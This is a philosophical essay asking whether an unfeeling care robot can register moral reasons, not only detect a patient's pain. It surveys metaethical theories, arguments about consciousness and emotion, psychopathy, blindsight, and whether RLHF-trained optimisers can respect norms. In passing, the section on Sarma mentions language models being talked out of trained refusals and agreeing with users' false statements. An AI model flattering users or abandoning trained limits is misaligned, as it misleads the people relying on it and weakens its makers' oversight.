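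Lutz thinks non-naturalism faces a greater problem than explaining why moral beliefs match moral facts. A non-naturalist could explain the match by saying that natural facts, such as the patient's pain, both determine the moral facts and cause people's moral beliefs. But Lutz holds that knowledge requires a connection between belief and fact that one could express with "because", and that non-natural moral facts cannot provide it.

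This dispute matters less for comparing the nurse with the robot than one might expect. If Enoch's explanation works for her, it could also work for a robot that learned its priorities from people like her, since the robot would inherit the rough match between their priorities and the normative facts. A robot that got its priorities in some other way would need a separate explanation. If Enoch's explanation fails, the nurse may have no more access to normative facts than the robot does. The objector could still claim that humans have a special faculty of rational insight, but would then have to explain how facts that cause nothing can guide that faculty.

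### If judgements about reasons express attitudes or plans

Expressivists start from what people are doing when they judge that something is a reason. Allan Gibbard holds, roughly, that they are planning. To judge that the patient's pain is a reason to give her the drug is to plan to count pain in favour of giving it in situations like hers. Planning is different from detecting. Someone who decides to take an umbrella may have detected clouds, but she doesn't detect anything further by deciding.

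If Gibbard is right, registering the reason requires both detecting the pain and having a plan that gives it weight. The logging robot only detects the pain. The objector is right that the robot lacks something, but calling it "awareness" is misleading, because there is no further fact that the robot has failed to notice. Engineers might be able to supply the plan. A robot with a standing policy of counting pain in favour of relief, applied to imaginary cases as well as real ones, would have something at least similar to the nurse's plan.

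Lenman defends another version, on which talk of reasons expresses people's desires after they have used their critical intelligence to put them in order. He insists that a space of reasons is a space of desires only from the point of view of the one who has them. An engineer who reads a list of the robot's goals learns facts about the robot, whereas the nurse is thinking about the patient, not about her own desires. Lenman also says that a person must stably identify with the desires. This condition is harder for a machine to meet than having plans, and it is less clear what would count as meeting it.

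Expressivists also have to explain sentences that don't express the relevant attitude. Frank and Klincewicz give the example "if stealing is wrong, then stealing bread is wrong", which a person can accept without disapproving of stealing. The robot could likewise say that if pain is a reason to give the drug to the woman in bed four, it is also a reason to give it to the man in bed five. It could draw the right conclusions from this without planning to help either of them. So if expressivism is true, a machine's fluent reasoning about reasons is poor evidence that it has registered one.

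Antirealists, who believe that morality comes from human attitudes, may wonder what a machine could add. Klincewicz and Frank compare an AI built on antirealist assumptions with an automated food critic, whose sophisticated opinions are ultimately a matter of taste. They also think that antirealism leaves little discernible difference between a moral belief and a bias. In one experiment, participants chose how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. They preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but they preferred the gamble when the experimenters described the first option as 400 certain deaths. A realist can say that at least one of these reactions gets the reasons wrong.

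An expressivist can also criticise people whose answer changes with the wording of the form. Anyone who cares about how many people live, and not about how a form describes them, will want to give the same answer both times. Lenman makes a similar point in reply to Enoch, who holds that someone deciding between law and philosophy must assume there are irreducible normative truths to discover, or the choice would be arbitrary. Lenman replies that people's own concerns are enough to make some choices stupid, such as taking a job that leads them to drink heavily. By the same reasoning, a robot could weigh a patient's pain well or badly by the standard of concerns it has or shares, even if there were no irreducible normative truths.

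Dasgupta claims that there are no facts to discover about the ethics of AI. If that is right, the moral microscope would show nothing about how machines should behave or how people should treat them. But Lenman imagines a version of Enoch who gives up his belief in irreducible normative truths and goes on caring about his family and friends as before. In the same way, a nurse who came to agree with Dasgupta would still have a patient in pain and could go on treating that pain as a reason to fetch the painkiller, as could a robot that already treated it as one.

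### Whether a judgement has to motivate

A nurse would puzzle her colleagues if she said that it was wrong to leave her patient in pain but that this gave her no inclination to help. Internalists can explain why, because they think a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, though exhaustion or another motive may defeat it. Externalists would say that a nurse normally helps because she has both this belief and a separate desire, such as the desire to be a good person, and that someone else could have the belief without the desire.

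Frank and Klincewicz think that internalism makes the engineer's task "order-of-magnitude" more difficult. If externalism is true, it may be enough to build a machine that can tell right from wrong. If internalism is true, the machine also needs an internal system of motives in which its judgements incline it to act. They find it mysterious what motivation could be for an AI, which in their view can behave but cannot act on its own. They suggest that the easiest machine to build would be externalist and would treat moral judgements as beliefs, though they accept that a theory of morality isn't true just because a machine based on it is easier to build.

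Internalism makes it harder for an artificial system to register reasons, but how much harder depends on what motivation is. If motivation is just a tendency to choose in line with a consideration unless something else outweighs it, a robot that counts the patient's pain in favour of giving the drug already has it. If motivation is wanting the patient to be comfortable in the way the nurse does, engineers may not know how to build it or how to tell whether they have succeeded.

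Some philosophers say that a moral judgement is a single state, a "besire", that both represents how things are and moves a person to act. Critics reply that no single state can do both, because beliefs should change with the evidence and desires needn't. If the patient turns out to be comfortable, the nurse should drop her belief that the patient is in pain, but she will still want her patients to be comfortable. Engineers could avoid this difficulty by giving the robot a pain reading that changes with the evidence and a separate, stable tendency to count pain in favour of relieving it. An internalist would then have to say whether the reading and the tendency together amount to a moral judgement.

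Each row of the table gives the verdict on the care robot if the theory in that row is true.

| Theory | Is detecting the pain enough? | Is awareness a further condition? | Could a machine meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive naturalism | No. The robot must also detect the natural fact that makes the pain count in favour of the drug | It must use that fact in deciding, but perhaps not think of it as a reason | Yes, in principle, though engineers may not know which fact to use |
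| Desire-based views | No. The pain is a reason for the robot only if the drug would serve something it wants | Yes, but only once the robot has a reason to be aware of | Only if it can have desires, or goals enough like them |
| Constructivism | No | Yes. It must be able to examine and endorse its inclinations | Possibly, if it can reflect on them |
| Non-naturalism | No. The pain's status as a reason has no effect on any sensor | Yes. It needs a belief or some other grasp of the normative fact | Perhaps as well as humans can, if it learns from them |
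| Expressivism | No | It needs a plan or attitude, rather than awareness of another fact | Plausibly for plans, less clearly for desires it identifies with |
| Internalism, as an addition to any of these | No | A moral judgement must also bring some motivation | Yes if motivation is a tendency to choose, unclear if it is more |

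## Whether awareness of reasons requires consciousness or emotion

A good nurse considers her patient's pain when she decides what to do, and seeing it also troubles her, partly because she knows what it is like to hurt. Several philosophers think that recognizing another person's pain as a moral reason requires a feeling like this, or at least having felt something at some time. If they are right, a robot with no experiences couldn't register the moral reason to give the painkiller, however it used its reading of the patient's pain.

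### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes a moral zombie, a philosophical zombie that would give to charity, stand up for the vulnerable, insult people and betray them just as humans do, but would feel no pleasure, pain, guilt or empathy. Véliz argues that we can't imagine such a creature as a moral agent, though the creature itself seems imaginable. Algorithms already decide who gets a job or a loan, but Véliz argues that they aren't moral agents either, because they have no subjective experience.

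The argument is about sentience, which Véliz defines as the capacity for, at a minimum, subjective experience of pleasure and pain. One can set it out in four steps:

1. To act for a moral reason is to respond to something that matters to the agent, because the agent understands its moral significance.
2. Nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is like.
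3. A being that feels nothing lacks this knowledge, and nothing matters to it.
4. So a being that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons.

Suppose a robot offers to help whenever it sees someone carrying something heavy, and it takes the bags of a woman struggling with her groceries. Véliz thinks her struggling is only an instruction for the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve her arms and no idea how aching arms feel. In another example, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz thinks that if the zombie has never felt pain, it is unclear whether it has responded to the reason she gave.

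Véliz thinks people must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, but they need not have felt the same pain as the person they help. Someone who has never given birth can want to ease the pain of a woman in labour. This general sense of pleasure and pain serves as an "internal moral lab". People considering an act imagine what it would do to others, and the memory of being hurt makes them flinch from causing an injury. Without any of this, a robot's values would just be items on a list, perhaps each with a number for its importance.

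Véliz also denies that algorithms are autonomous. Arpaly distinguished eight things that philosophers have meant by autonomy, and Véliz rejects six of them as tests of moral agency. One of the six is moving around without help, which even a tornado can do. The other two are governing oneself and responding to reasons. Véliz thinks algorithms can do neither, because people can reprogram an algorithm but can't persuade it. For example, for-profit colleges in the United States use software to find potential customers in poor areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. The software can't quit or wonder whether it is wrong to prey on these people. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, likewise describes as plausible views on which autonomy requires phenomenal consciousness.

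But being unable to question one's task is a different defect from being unable to feel. The colleges' software would still be unable to question its task if engineers gave it feelings. A moral zombie would quit jobs and give in to arguments as often as anyone else, since by definition it behaves as people do. Véliz says it still wouldn't own its goals, because nothing moves it. So the case for requiring consciousness depends on the claims about feeling in steps 2 and 3, which the limits of college-marketing software don't support.

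People who are born unable to feel physical pain give some reason to doubt step 2. Suppose one of them is standing on a stranger's foot, and the stranger asks her to move because it hurts. She has seen people in pain cry and limp, she knows that they hate it, and she moves. She seems to have responded to the stranger's reason. Véliz could reply that the woman has known grief and embarrassment, so she knows what it is like to suffer. That is a fair reply, but it needs an explanation of what grief and embarrassment teach her about a crushed foot that she couldn't learn from people's complaints about their feet.

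Feeling is also clearly not enough to register a reason. If the robot that only logs pain felt a sharp pang whenever a patient grimaced, it would still only log numbers. Véliz can accept this, since the claim is only that sentience is necessary. Still, the robot would begin to register the reason only when its reading of the patient's pain, or its own pang, started to affect how it compared its options. If another robot already uses its pain reading that way, it isn't obvious what a pang would add.

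Step 2 also doesn't cover many everyday reasons. A robot can take the wet floor as a reason to walk around it without understanding anyone's suffering. To rule this out, Véliz would have to rely on the claim that nothing matters to an unfeeling being, and extend it from moral reasons to all reasons.

### Pride, shame and blame

Himma reaches a similar conclusion by asking who is accountable. Himma argues that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as the wrongness of intentionally harming people, identifying the facts that make one rule relevant and another irrelevant, and applying the rules to clear cases. Someone with this capacity can see, for instance, that pointing a loaded gun at a person's head and pulling the trigger falls under the rule against killing.

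Himma thinks these abilities presuppose consciousness, although none is defined in terms of it, mainly because accountability makes sense only for conscious beings. In his view, it is rational to praise, reward or punish something only if it can feel emotions such as pride and shame, however sophisticated its computations are.

Himma may well be right that shaming a robot is pointless, but that argument is about what people should do after an agent has acted. It would take a further argument to show that the agent couldn't recognise reasons beforehand. A witness who could never feel shame might still see as clearly as anyone that the loaded gun was a reason to shout.

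Véliz also has a practical worry that if people start blaming algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and were supposed to supervise them may escape responsibility, and will have less incentive to be careful. This is a good reason to hold the hospital and the manufacturer responsible when a care robot harms someone, and it is equally good whether or not the robot registers reasons.

### What emotions might reveal

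Emotions could matter even to someone who understands pain, because they may be how people find out that something is wrong. Hutton argues for this in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, using Leo Tolstoy's account of an execution in Paris. As a young man, Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress, on which the death penalty is sometimes justified because it helps society to evolve. After he saw the guillotine cut off a head and heard it thump into a box, he decided that no theory of progress could justify the execution.

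Tolstoy had learned no new fact that his theory couldn't accommodate. He already knew what guillotines do, and if a friend had mentioned the thump in a debate about progress, it would have been a weak objection. If he had only paid closer attention, he should have kept applying his theory. Hutton concludes that Tolstoy must have been in some state with moral content, and proposes that it was an emotion. On this account, Tolstoy felt horror and repugnance, came to believe on that basis that the execution was wrong, and then gave up the theory because it conflicted with this belief.

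On Hutton's account, emotions draw on memory, imagination and background knowledge as well as on what is in view. Upbringing and later experience shape them for better or worse, and some people come to feel revulsion at harmless sexual preferences. A virtuous person's emotions tend to fit their objects, as anger does when the deed really is an offence. Someone whose emotions sometimes mislead her can still gain moral knowledge from them if she notices signs that a particular emotion is misleading and discounts it.

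Emotions also direct attention. When someone hears what sounds like an insult, her rising anger keeps her attention on the speaker, and it may fade when she notices his wry smile. Hutton therefore suggests that emotional sensitivity explains why good people notice what matters. If so, Joan noticed the uncomfortable woman on the subway because she was already disposed to care, and a robot that copied only where Joan looks would copy an effect of her sensitivity without copying the sensitivity itself.

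All this is about properties like wrongness and cruelty, but someone could be aware that a thing is bad without seeing a reason for herself to act. Müller (2020), in *Perceptualism and the epistemology of normative reasons*, points out that philosophers have worked harder on how people apprehend values than on how they apprehend reasons. Müller defends a kind of perception-like access to practical reasons that depend on a person's concerns. A birdwatcher might be aware in this way that a rustle in the reeds is a reason to stop talking. Someone with no interest in birds would not have that reason.

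Hutton's proposal is plausible as an account of people. Some philosophers would say that Tolstoy was only applying a moral belief he already had, perhaps that one mustn't kill a helpless man. But they would have to say the same about every such conversion, which Hutton considers ad hoc. Still, Hutton compares emotion with other human capacities, so it doesn't follow that nothing else could do what emotion does.

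Suppose the care robot has a rule that patients must be washed by eight, and has also learned from thousands of cases what good nurses do. One morning it finds a man weeping beside his wife, who died at seven. Its learned response to the scene conflicts sharply with the rule, takes over its attention, draws on everything it knows about the couple, and makes it leave them alone and revise the rule. This response does what horror did for Tolstoy. Anyone who says the response must also *feel* like something has to explain what the feeling would do that the response doesn't.

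### Semler's unfeeling agent

Semler takes up this challenge by asking whether engineers could build a moral agent if they could give a robot any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler agrees that the robot would need access consciousness, since information can guide its decisions only if other parts of the robot can use it. But Semler argues that four capacities required for moral agency can each exist without phenomenal consciousness. Other philosophers had already argued that people can act well on a given occasion without being conscious of their reasons. Semler makes the stronger claim that something could be a moral agent without ever being phenomenally conscious.

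The first capacity is action. On the standard theory, someone acts intentionally when her beliefs, desires and intentions cause what she does in the right way. Examples suggest that these states need not be conscious. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on the whiteboard, and she may feel no craving for it. Her more basic desire, to share what she knows, needn't come with a feeling either. Ambre raises her arm without noticing that she intends to. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the desire.

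Semler next considers moral concepts, and thinks that having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. For example, somebody who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. A person can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any. Pain is a harder case because how it feels is so central to it. But Semler points out that people also have a third-personal concept of pain, which they use when someone else is hurt. A robot with only this concept could know that people want their pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to know what one's obligations are.

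Raffaele Rodogno disagrees and holds that only a being with moral emotions can master the concept of moral wrongness. Rodogno compares such a being to someone who can see colours. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches could make most of the inferences that sighted people make about red, but Rodogno thinks she couldn't grasp why colours are associated with moods. Semler replies that the woman could learn that blue calms people, and could work out that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Even if she couldn't make a few of the inferences, it would be odd to conclude that she had no concept of red.

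The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. People often notice a reason because of how they feel, but they can also learn that someone is in pain by being told, or by knowing what pain does to the brain. Semler thinks it matters whether an agent gets the information, not how. The agent must then adjust its decision, as someone dividing money between two people should if she learns that one of them stole from the other. Véliz says that an agent must also "feel the pull" of such reasons. Semler answers that if a woman had made many decisions like this one, and we discovered that feelings had influenced none of them, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also make decisions worse. Ronald Arkin has argued that robot soldiers might behave better than human ones because fear and frustration wouldn't cloud their judgment.

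Finally, a moral agent must understand why acts are wrong, not just consult a rulebook. On Alison Hills's account, which Semler borrows, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give that explanation in her own words, draw the right conclusion from it, and do the same for similar acts. These are abilities to reason. Semler accepts that experience can deepen them, but Cillian understood disloyalty well enough to avoid it before a friend betrayed him. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

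### The cook with no sense of taste

Véliz accepts that people can understand kinds of suffering they have never had, and insists only that they need some experience to start from. The examples of Kaitlyn, Thea, Cillian and people who worry about octopuses don't test that claim, because all of them have plenty of experiences and lack only a particular one. Semler acknowledges this problem and admits that the possibility of moral understanding without any consciousness is to some extent speculative, because nothing that exists understands morality without being conscious.

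Semler replies by asking what the starting point is for. Mel has been sad, but that doesn't tell her what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent her for assuming that it did. If her own experience is a poor guide to depression, it probably isn't what makes her understand that depression matters.

On the other hand, someone who has tasted salty soup can get some idea of what it means for the Dead Sea to be far saltier, while someone who has never tasted anything has only the percentage. The nurse's worst toothache may help her in the same way. She can't tell from it how her patient feels, but it gives her something to scale up from when the patient says that this pain is much worse.

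This seems right about knowing what pain is like, but it doesn't show that the nurse needs the toothache to register the reason. A cook born without a sense of taste could learn that three spoonfuls of salt will ruin a pot of soup, and could easily take this as a reason not to add another. She might misjudge an unfamiliar dish, or be slow to see why a guest had pushed his plate away. A robot that had never hurt might misjudge some patients, but its mistakes wouldn't show that it never took anyone's pain as a reason. Semler cites a related point from Lidal Dror about people who have never suffered a particular kind of oppression. They may not know exactly how it feels, but what matters is that it hurt, and perhaps how much.

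Semler also appeals to the zombie, which uses moral concepts just as humans do because it works in the same way. If it has harmed someone, it can explain why that was wrong and offer to make amends. This is unlikely to persuade Véliz, who accepts that the zombie would behave like this but denies that it acts for moral reasons. The zombie illustrates the disagreement, but neither side can use it as evidence. Some researchers think zombies are impossible. If they are right, a machine that copied every relevant function would satisfy the consciousness requirement without any separate step to make it conscious.

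### Motivation without feeling

The cook presumably cares whether her guests enjoy their soup. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that people also need sentiments. She quotes David Shoemaker's claim that a being unable to feel would be unable to care, so its options would be "flat and without salience", each as good as any other. Véliz thinks engineers are speaking only figuratively when they say an AI system has drives, because an agent can change course for a reason only if it feels moved by it.

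Semler accepts that feelings are strong motivators, since people enjoy helping and feel guilty when they don't. But if only feelings could motivate people morally, that would suggest hedonistic psychological egoism, the theory that everyone always acts for their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject this theory because people sometimes help for another person's sake, or just because it is right. Semler infers that moral motivation could survive without feelings. An unfeeling agent could want others to be well off, and might even have more desires about other people than about itself, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying the selfish ones.

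The part about egoism is too quick. Véliz can hold that the nurse helps entirely for her patient's sake, not in order to feel better, and that the nurse would never have cared about the patient if she felt nothing. Egoism is a theory about what people aim at, so someone can reject it and still believe that feelings are what make anything worth aiming at.

Semler's better argument relies on an account of desire. Many contemporary followers of Hume define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, rather than by any feeling. On this view, a robot can have desires that it doesn't feel, even if Hume is right that beliefs need desires to produce action. If the robot persistently looks for ways to make patients comfortable, gives up methods that don't work, and sacrifices other goals for their comfort, then it wants them to be comfortable in the sense that explains action. Véliz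 could reply that the robot doesn't really want this, but if the reason is that it feels no desire, the reply just repeats the claim that Semler disputes.

Shoemaker's flat landscape doesn't fit such a robot very well either. The robot ranks relieving the patient above tidying the shelf because the patient is in pain, so its options are not all on the same level. One might still hesitate to say that it cares, and perhaps it can't act from kindness or deserve thanks. But an agent can plausibly register a reason without caring in the full human sense.

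Semler concedes that an unfeeling agent would be very different from a person. It would feel no anger at injustice and no satisfaction at having done the right thing. Humans without feelings might struggle to notice moral problems in time to act, and the agent would need some other way to notice them. Semler thinks such an agent is still a long way from being built.

### Psychopaths

Psychopaths lack many of the feelings in question. They show little guilt, remorse or sympathy for their victims, though many are as intelligent as anyone else. Véliz says they can discuss moral arguments and report what others consider wrong, but have no moral convictions of their own. On this description, they detect their victims' pain but don't appreciate it as a moral reason, which is much what the objector says about the robot.

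But a psychopath who ignores his victim's pain might lack awareness of the reason, motivation to act on it, or something else. Semler cites Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong for the possibility that psychopaths understand and correctly apply moral concepts but lack the motivation to act accordingly. Paul Litton points instead to psychopaths' wide-ranging problems governing their own behaviour rationally. A man who regularly wrecks his own plans is likely to neglect other people's interests too, and a lack of sympathy may have little to do with it.

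One way to investigate is to ask people to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting a colleague would usually be wrong even if the office rules allowed it, while coming to work in pyjamas would be fine if they did. Semler thinks moral concepts plausibly require at least the ability to tell the two kinds of norm apart. So if a psychopath couldn't distinguish them, that would be evidence that he lacked moral concepts, which might explain why he missed moral reasons. If he could, that would show only that he can classify wrongs. He might still give them no weight in his decisions, just as an anthropologist can learn which acts a village considers taboo without giving the taboos any weight in hers.

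A prisoner hoping for release also has a motive to give the answers he thinks the examiner wants. His choices would reveal more when he has nothing to gain or lose. Suppose he can take either of two equally good chairs, and moving one would wake a man in pain. If he reliably takes the other chair, the man's pain matters to him, though perhaps not much. If he picks at random but can explain exactly why waking the man would be unkind, one could say that he knows the reason but isn't moved by it, though an internalist would say that he doesn't really judge it unkind.

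Philosophers also draw opposite conclusions from comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Jeanette Kennett argues that autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate and make moral judgements, so moral agency doesn't require empathy. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. In the research that Aaltola relies on, psychopaths have high cognitive empathy and low affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse. Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy, which a robot without experiences couldn't have. These are broad generalisations about very varied groups, and Aaltola's conclusion depends on psychopaths not being moral agents at all, rather than being bad ones.

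Psychopaths are conscious and feel pleasure and pain, so their behaviour can't show directly what a being with no experiences would be missing. Véliz suggests that they may be less sentient than other people, citing work by Sarah Brislin and colleagues that links tolerance of pain with callousness, and that moral emotions may require a minimum of sensitivity. That is possible, but a correlation doesn't show that feeling less pain makes people callous, since a third factor might cause both. People born unable to feel physical pain would be a better test, because if insensitivity to pain were enough to cause callousness, they should be among the most callous people.

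Neil Levy's views show that the two issues are separate. Véliz cites Levy for the claim that psychopaths don't respond to moral reasons *as* moral reasons. According to Madva's *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019), Levy also argues that phenomenal consciousness is entirely unnecessary for moral responsibility and that only access consciousness is relevant. Levy made these claims in different works, but they are consistent. Psychopaths' deficit might lie in how information about other people's suffering affects their decisions. If so, someone could try to build what they lack into a machine.

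Drawing conclusions about robots from psychopaths is also risky because psychopaths have appetites, grudges and frequent boredom, with nothing like guilt to restrain them. A care robot would lack guilt too, but it needn't have any impulses that require restraint.

### Pain that doesn't bother anyone

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, say they feel pain but don't mind it. They may be able to tell a doctor where a pinprick is and how strong it is without pulling away or showing distress. So they seem to have the sensation without whatever normally makes people want it to stop.

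Suppose the nurse had this condition and rested her hand on a hot steriliser. She would feel the burn but might leave her hand where it was. She could still be aware of a reason to move it, since she could know that heat destroys skin and take her hand away for that reason, much as she would move a hot pan off a plastic worktop. If the pain itself really doesn't bother her, it may give her no reason to stop it, and then she wouldn't be overlooking one. So the condition affects motivation, but it isn't a clear case of someone who has a reason and is unaware of it.

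Asymbolia suggests that bare sensation isn't what makes pain seem like a reason. Véliz can say that patients with the condition lack the felt badness of pain, which is also an experience, while Semler can say that they lack pain's normal effects, such as seizing attention and making people try to stop it. The patients have lost both, so the condition can't show which matters.

The evidence from asymbolia is also about a person's own pain, whereas the robot has to respond to somebody else's. To learn more, researchers would have to find out whether people with asymbolia stop treating other people's injuries as reasons to help. Even those results might not apply to a robot with damage sensors and no experiences, because it would never have minded anything, while most people with asymbolia minded pain for years before their brain damage and may still rely on what they learned.

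### Seeing without seeming to see

Damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision can leave people with blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when made to guess what is there or where it is, they can do much better than chance. They detect things without reporting any experience of them, which is roughly the robot's situation in the simple argument.

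Suppose a thirsty patient has a glass of water in the part of her visual field where she sees nothing. She might point to it correctly when told to guess, but she is unlikely to reach for it unprompted. She wants a drink and knows that a glass of water would be a reason to reach, but she lacks the information in a form she can use. She is like a robot whose pain reading goes into a log that no other part of it reads. She has detected the water without registering a reason, and her grasp of reasons is not the cause of the failure.

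A blindsight patient has lost both the experience of seeing and the ability to use the information freely, so it would be hasty to conclude that she needs the experience to register a reason. Ned Block, who distinguished phenomenal from access consciousness, imagined a patient who had lost only the experience. This patient has taught herself to guess without prompting, so she finds herself knowing what is in the blind area, though it still looks like nothing to her. If she found herself knowing there was a puddle ahead and stepped round it, she would surely have registered a reason to do so.

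As far as Block knew, no real patient can do this, and human brains may be unable to make visual information freely available without also producing an experience. That limit would be a fact about human brains, and an engineer can connect a robot's camera to its planning system whether or not the robot has visual experience. On the other hand, Block's patient steps round the puddle because she doesn't want to fall, and she knows how falling feels. She doesn't need visual experience to avoid the puddle, but Véliz could still say that she wouldn't mind getting hurt if she had never felt anything.

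## Whether a system built to optimise an objective can treat something as a reason

Some critics think the way machines choose what to do prevents them from responding to reasons, whether or not the machines have experiences. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Radha Sarma argues that a system built to maximise a score can never respond to norms, however capable it becomes. Sarma's main target is language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer and gives each one a score. Further training then adjusts the first model so its answers score higher. A care robot could learn in a similar way from nurses who rate how it treats patients.

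Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. "Don't give morphine to the patient in bed four" is a rule, and engineers can program it in. "Don't assert anything without enough evidence" is a norm, and it applies in situations that nobody has thought to list. According to Sarma, a system that responds to norms must have two things:

1. It has boundaries that it won't trade for anything else. Sarma calls this incommensurability.
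2. It has an alarm that stops whatever it is doing when it is about to cross such a boundary. Sarma calls this apophatic responsiveness.

Sarma argues that the alarm is needed because every physical system has limited energy, computing power and capacity to take in information. Such a system has to take shortcuts, which sometimes fail, so something must monitor them. A monitor that reasons would rely on the same fallible processes it is supposed to check, so it would need a second monitor, which would need a third. Sarma concludes that the alarm must interrupt the system directly, as a burn makes someone pull her hand off a stove before she thinks about it.

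Sarma's case against optimising systems runs roughly as follows:

1. This kind of training needs a single score, so engineers have to turn accuracy, politeness and safety into one number.
2. Anything that only adds to a number can be outweighed. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
3. A system that always picks the highest-scoring option never stops because going on is forbidden. If it stops, that is because stopping scored higher.
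4. Maximising the score determines everything that happens inside the system, so no other part of it could supply a boundary or an alarm.
5. So the system can't respond to norms.

Sarma thinks a huge penalty for crossing a boundary wouldn't help, because a large enough gain could still outweigh it. People can talk language models into giving answers that their makers trained them to refuse, and Sarma takes this as a sign that the refusals were only strong preferences.

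### What happens after training

The argument depends most heavily on step 4, Sarma's claim that maximising an objective "exhaustively" determines every change of state. If that were false, one part of a system could pursue a score while another part set limits on it.

Step 4 is plausible for a program that predicts the score of each option as it runs and takes the best one. It is much less plausible for a trained network. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, but engineers can then freeze the network's settings and use it without further scoring. The network need not calculate how many points an action would earn. A robot that lost points in training whenever it gave a drug to an allergic patient might have developed a mechanism that checks for allergies and stops the arm. If so, a reward of 101 points for giving the drug would not change its behaviour unless the engineers resumed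 training.

Sarma makes the same point about people. Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, but people don't live by calculating how to have more of them. Evolution left them with mechanisms that follow their own logic, including some at the front of the brain that can override an urge for a reward. This seems right, but the same could be said of a trained network. People also learn from rewards during their lives. A toddler who gets a smile for sharing a biscuit is more likely to share the next one, and may still come to share because her friend is sad. Sarma would need to explain why natural selection and smiles can produce something that responds to norms while training can't.

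Sarma answers that norm-responsiveness could not emerge from optimisation because the system would have to keep its boundaries and trade them off at the same time. But this is a contradiction only if the trained system is still maximising a score, which is the claim in step 4.

Sarma also points to failures, such as language models that agree with a user's false statements. But a nurse who falsifies a chart for a bribe has traded a boundary too, and Sarma would reasonably say that she has the capacity to stop and didn't use it. Failures alone therefore don't show that a system lacks the capacity.

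Even if Sarma is right about boundaries, most reasons don't work like boundaries. A good nurse weighs her patient's pain against the drowsiness the drug will cause, and she would be a worse nurse if she refused to trade one for the other. So a system that could only make trade-offs might still be able to treat pain as a reason, even if it couldn't treat anything as absolutely forbidden.

### Diana and Ernie

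The reply to Sarma assumes that how a system was produced doesn't settle what it now does. Philosophers dispute a related assumption about responsibility. In Alfred Mele's example, Diana makes a human zygote that grows into a man called Ernie. Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) discusses a version in which Diana's choices are the source of everything Ernie will ever do. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson saw no relevant difference between an agent somebody designed and one shaped by natural forces. Gudmunsen disagrees, holding that people are autonomous only if another agent's actions aren't the main causal source of their own.

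On this view, if an electrical storm happened to rewrite a woman's whole character, she would still be autonomous afterwards unless somebody had arranged the storm. Gudmunsen accepts this odd consequence.

Whoever is right about autonomy, Ernie could still register reasons. Suppose he becomes a nurse, fetches a painkiller for a patient, and puts it back when she says she wants to stay awake for her son. It would be very strange to say he missed the reasons here because of what Diana did before he was born. Gudmunsen also thinks a designed system can respond to moral reasons, and denies only that most designed systems could be responsible for what they do.

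A system's origins can still be evidence about how it works. If engineers trained a robot on nurses' ratings, it is worth checking whether the robot responds to patients' pain or to whatever earns a good rating.

### The Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen imagines a machine with an enormous database of moral decisions people have made and the circumstances of each. When the machine faces a new situation, it finds a relevantly identical one in the database and does exactly what the person did. Gudmunsen offers this machine as a counterexample to the claim that machines can't respond to moral reasons because nobody can write morality down as rules.

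The machine would sometimes behave oddly. In a hostage negotiation, it might begin by copying a very cautious negotiator. If the hostage-taker refused to surrender, the closest match in the database might be a much more aggressive negotiator, and the machine would prepare to storm the building. Gudmunsen thinks it would still be about as competent as people are on average. Ordinary facts determine what moral reasons there are, the machine responds to those facts, and it copies what someone did for those reasons. Gudmunsen concludes that it acts for the same reasons as that person.

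But no two situations are exactly alike, so something has to determine which differences matter. A patient in pain who is allergic to a drug isn't a good match for one who is in pain but not allergic, while blanket colour makes no difference. Gudmunsen suggests calibrating the machine until most people agree that it takes account of every morally relevant difference. If people do the calibrating, they are the ones who have to recognise that the allergy counts against giving the drug and the blanket colour doesn't, so the machine can rely on their awareness of reasons and need not have any of its own.

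Gudmunsen's main worry about the machine is deference. In an example from Alison Hills, Eleanor stops believing it is fine to eat meat just because a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong. Many philosophers object to this, though they wouldn't object to her taking her friend's word about a train time. Hills thinks the problem is that Eleanor doesn't grasp why eating meat is wrong, so she might not see that eating chicken is wrong too. Andreas Mogensen thinks a belief she acquires this way doesn't express who she is.

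Gudmunsen thinks the machine faces only a problem like Mogensen's. It has no moral sight of its own, so it can rely on people as reasonably as a blind man relies on directions. But because it always defers, its actions don't come from its own values, and it is neither autonomous nor responsible. Gudmunsen answers Hills's worry by saying that the machine must have moral understanding because it responds adequately to moral reasons. That is hard to reconcile with Gudmunsen's earlier concession that the machine might be unable to identify or understand the reasons it acts for.

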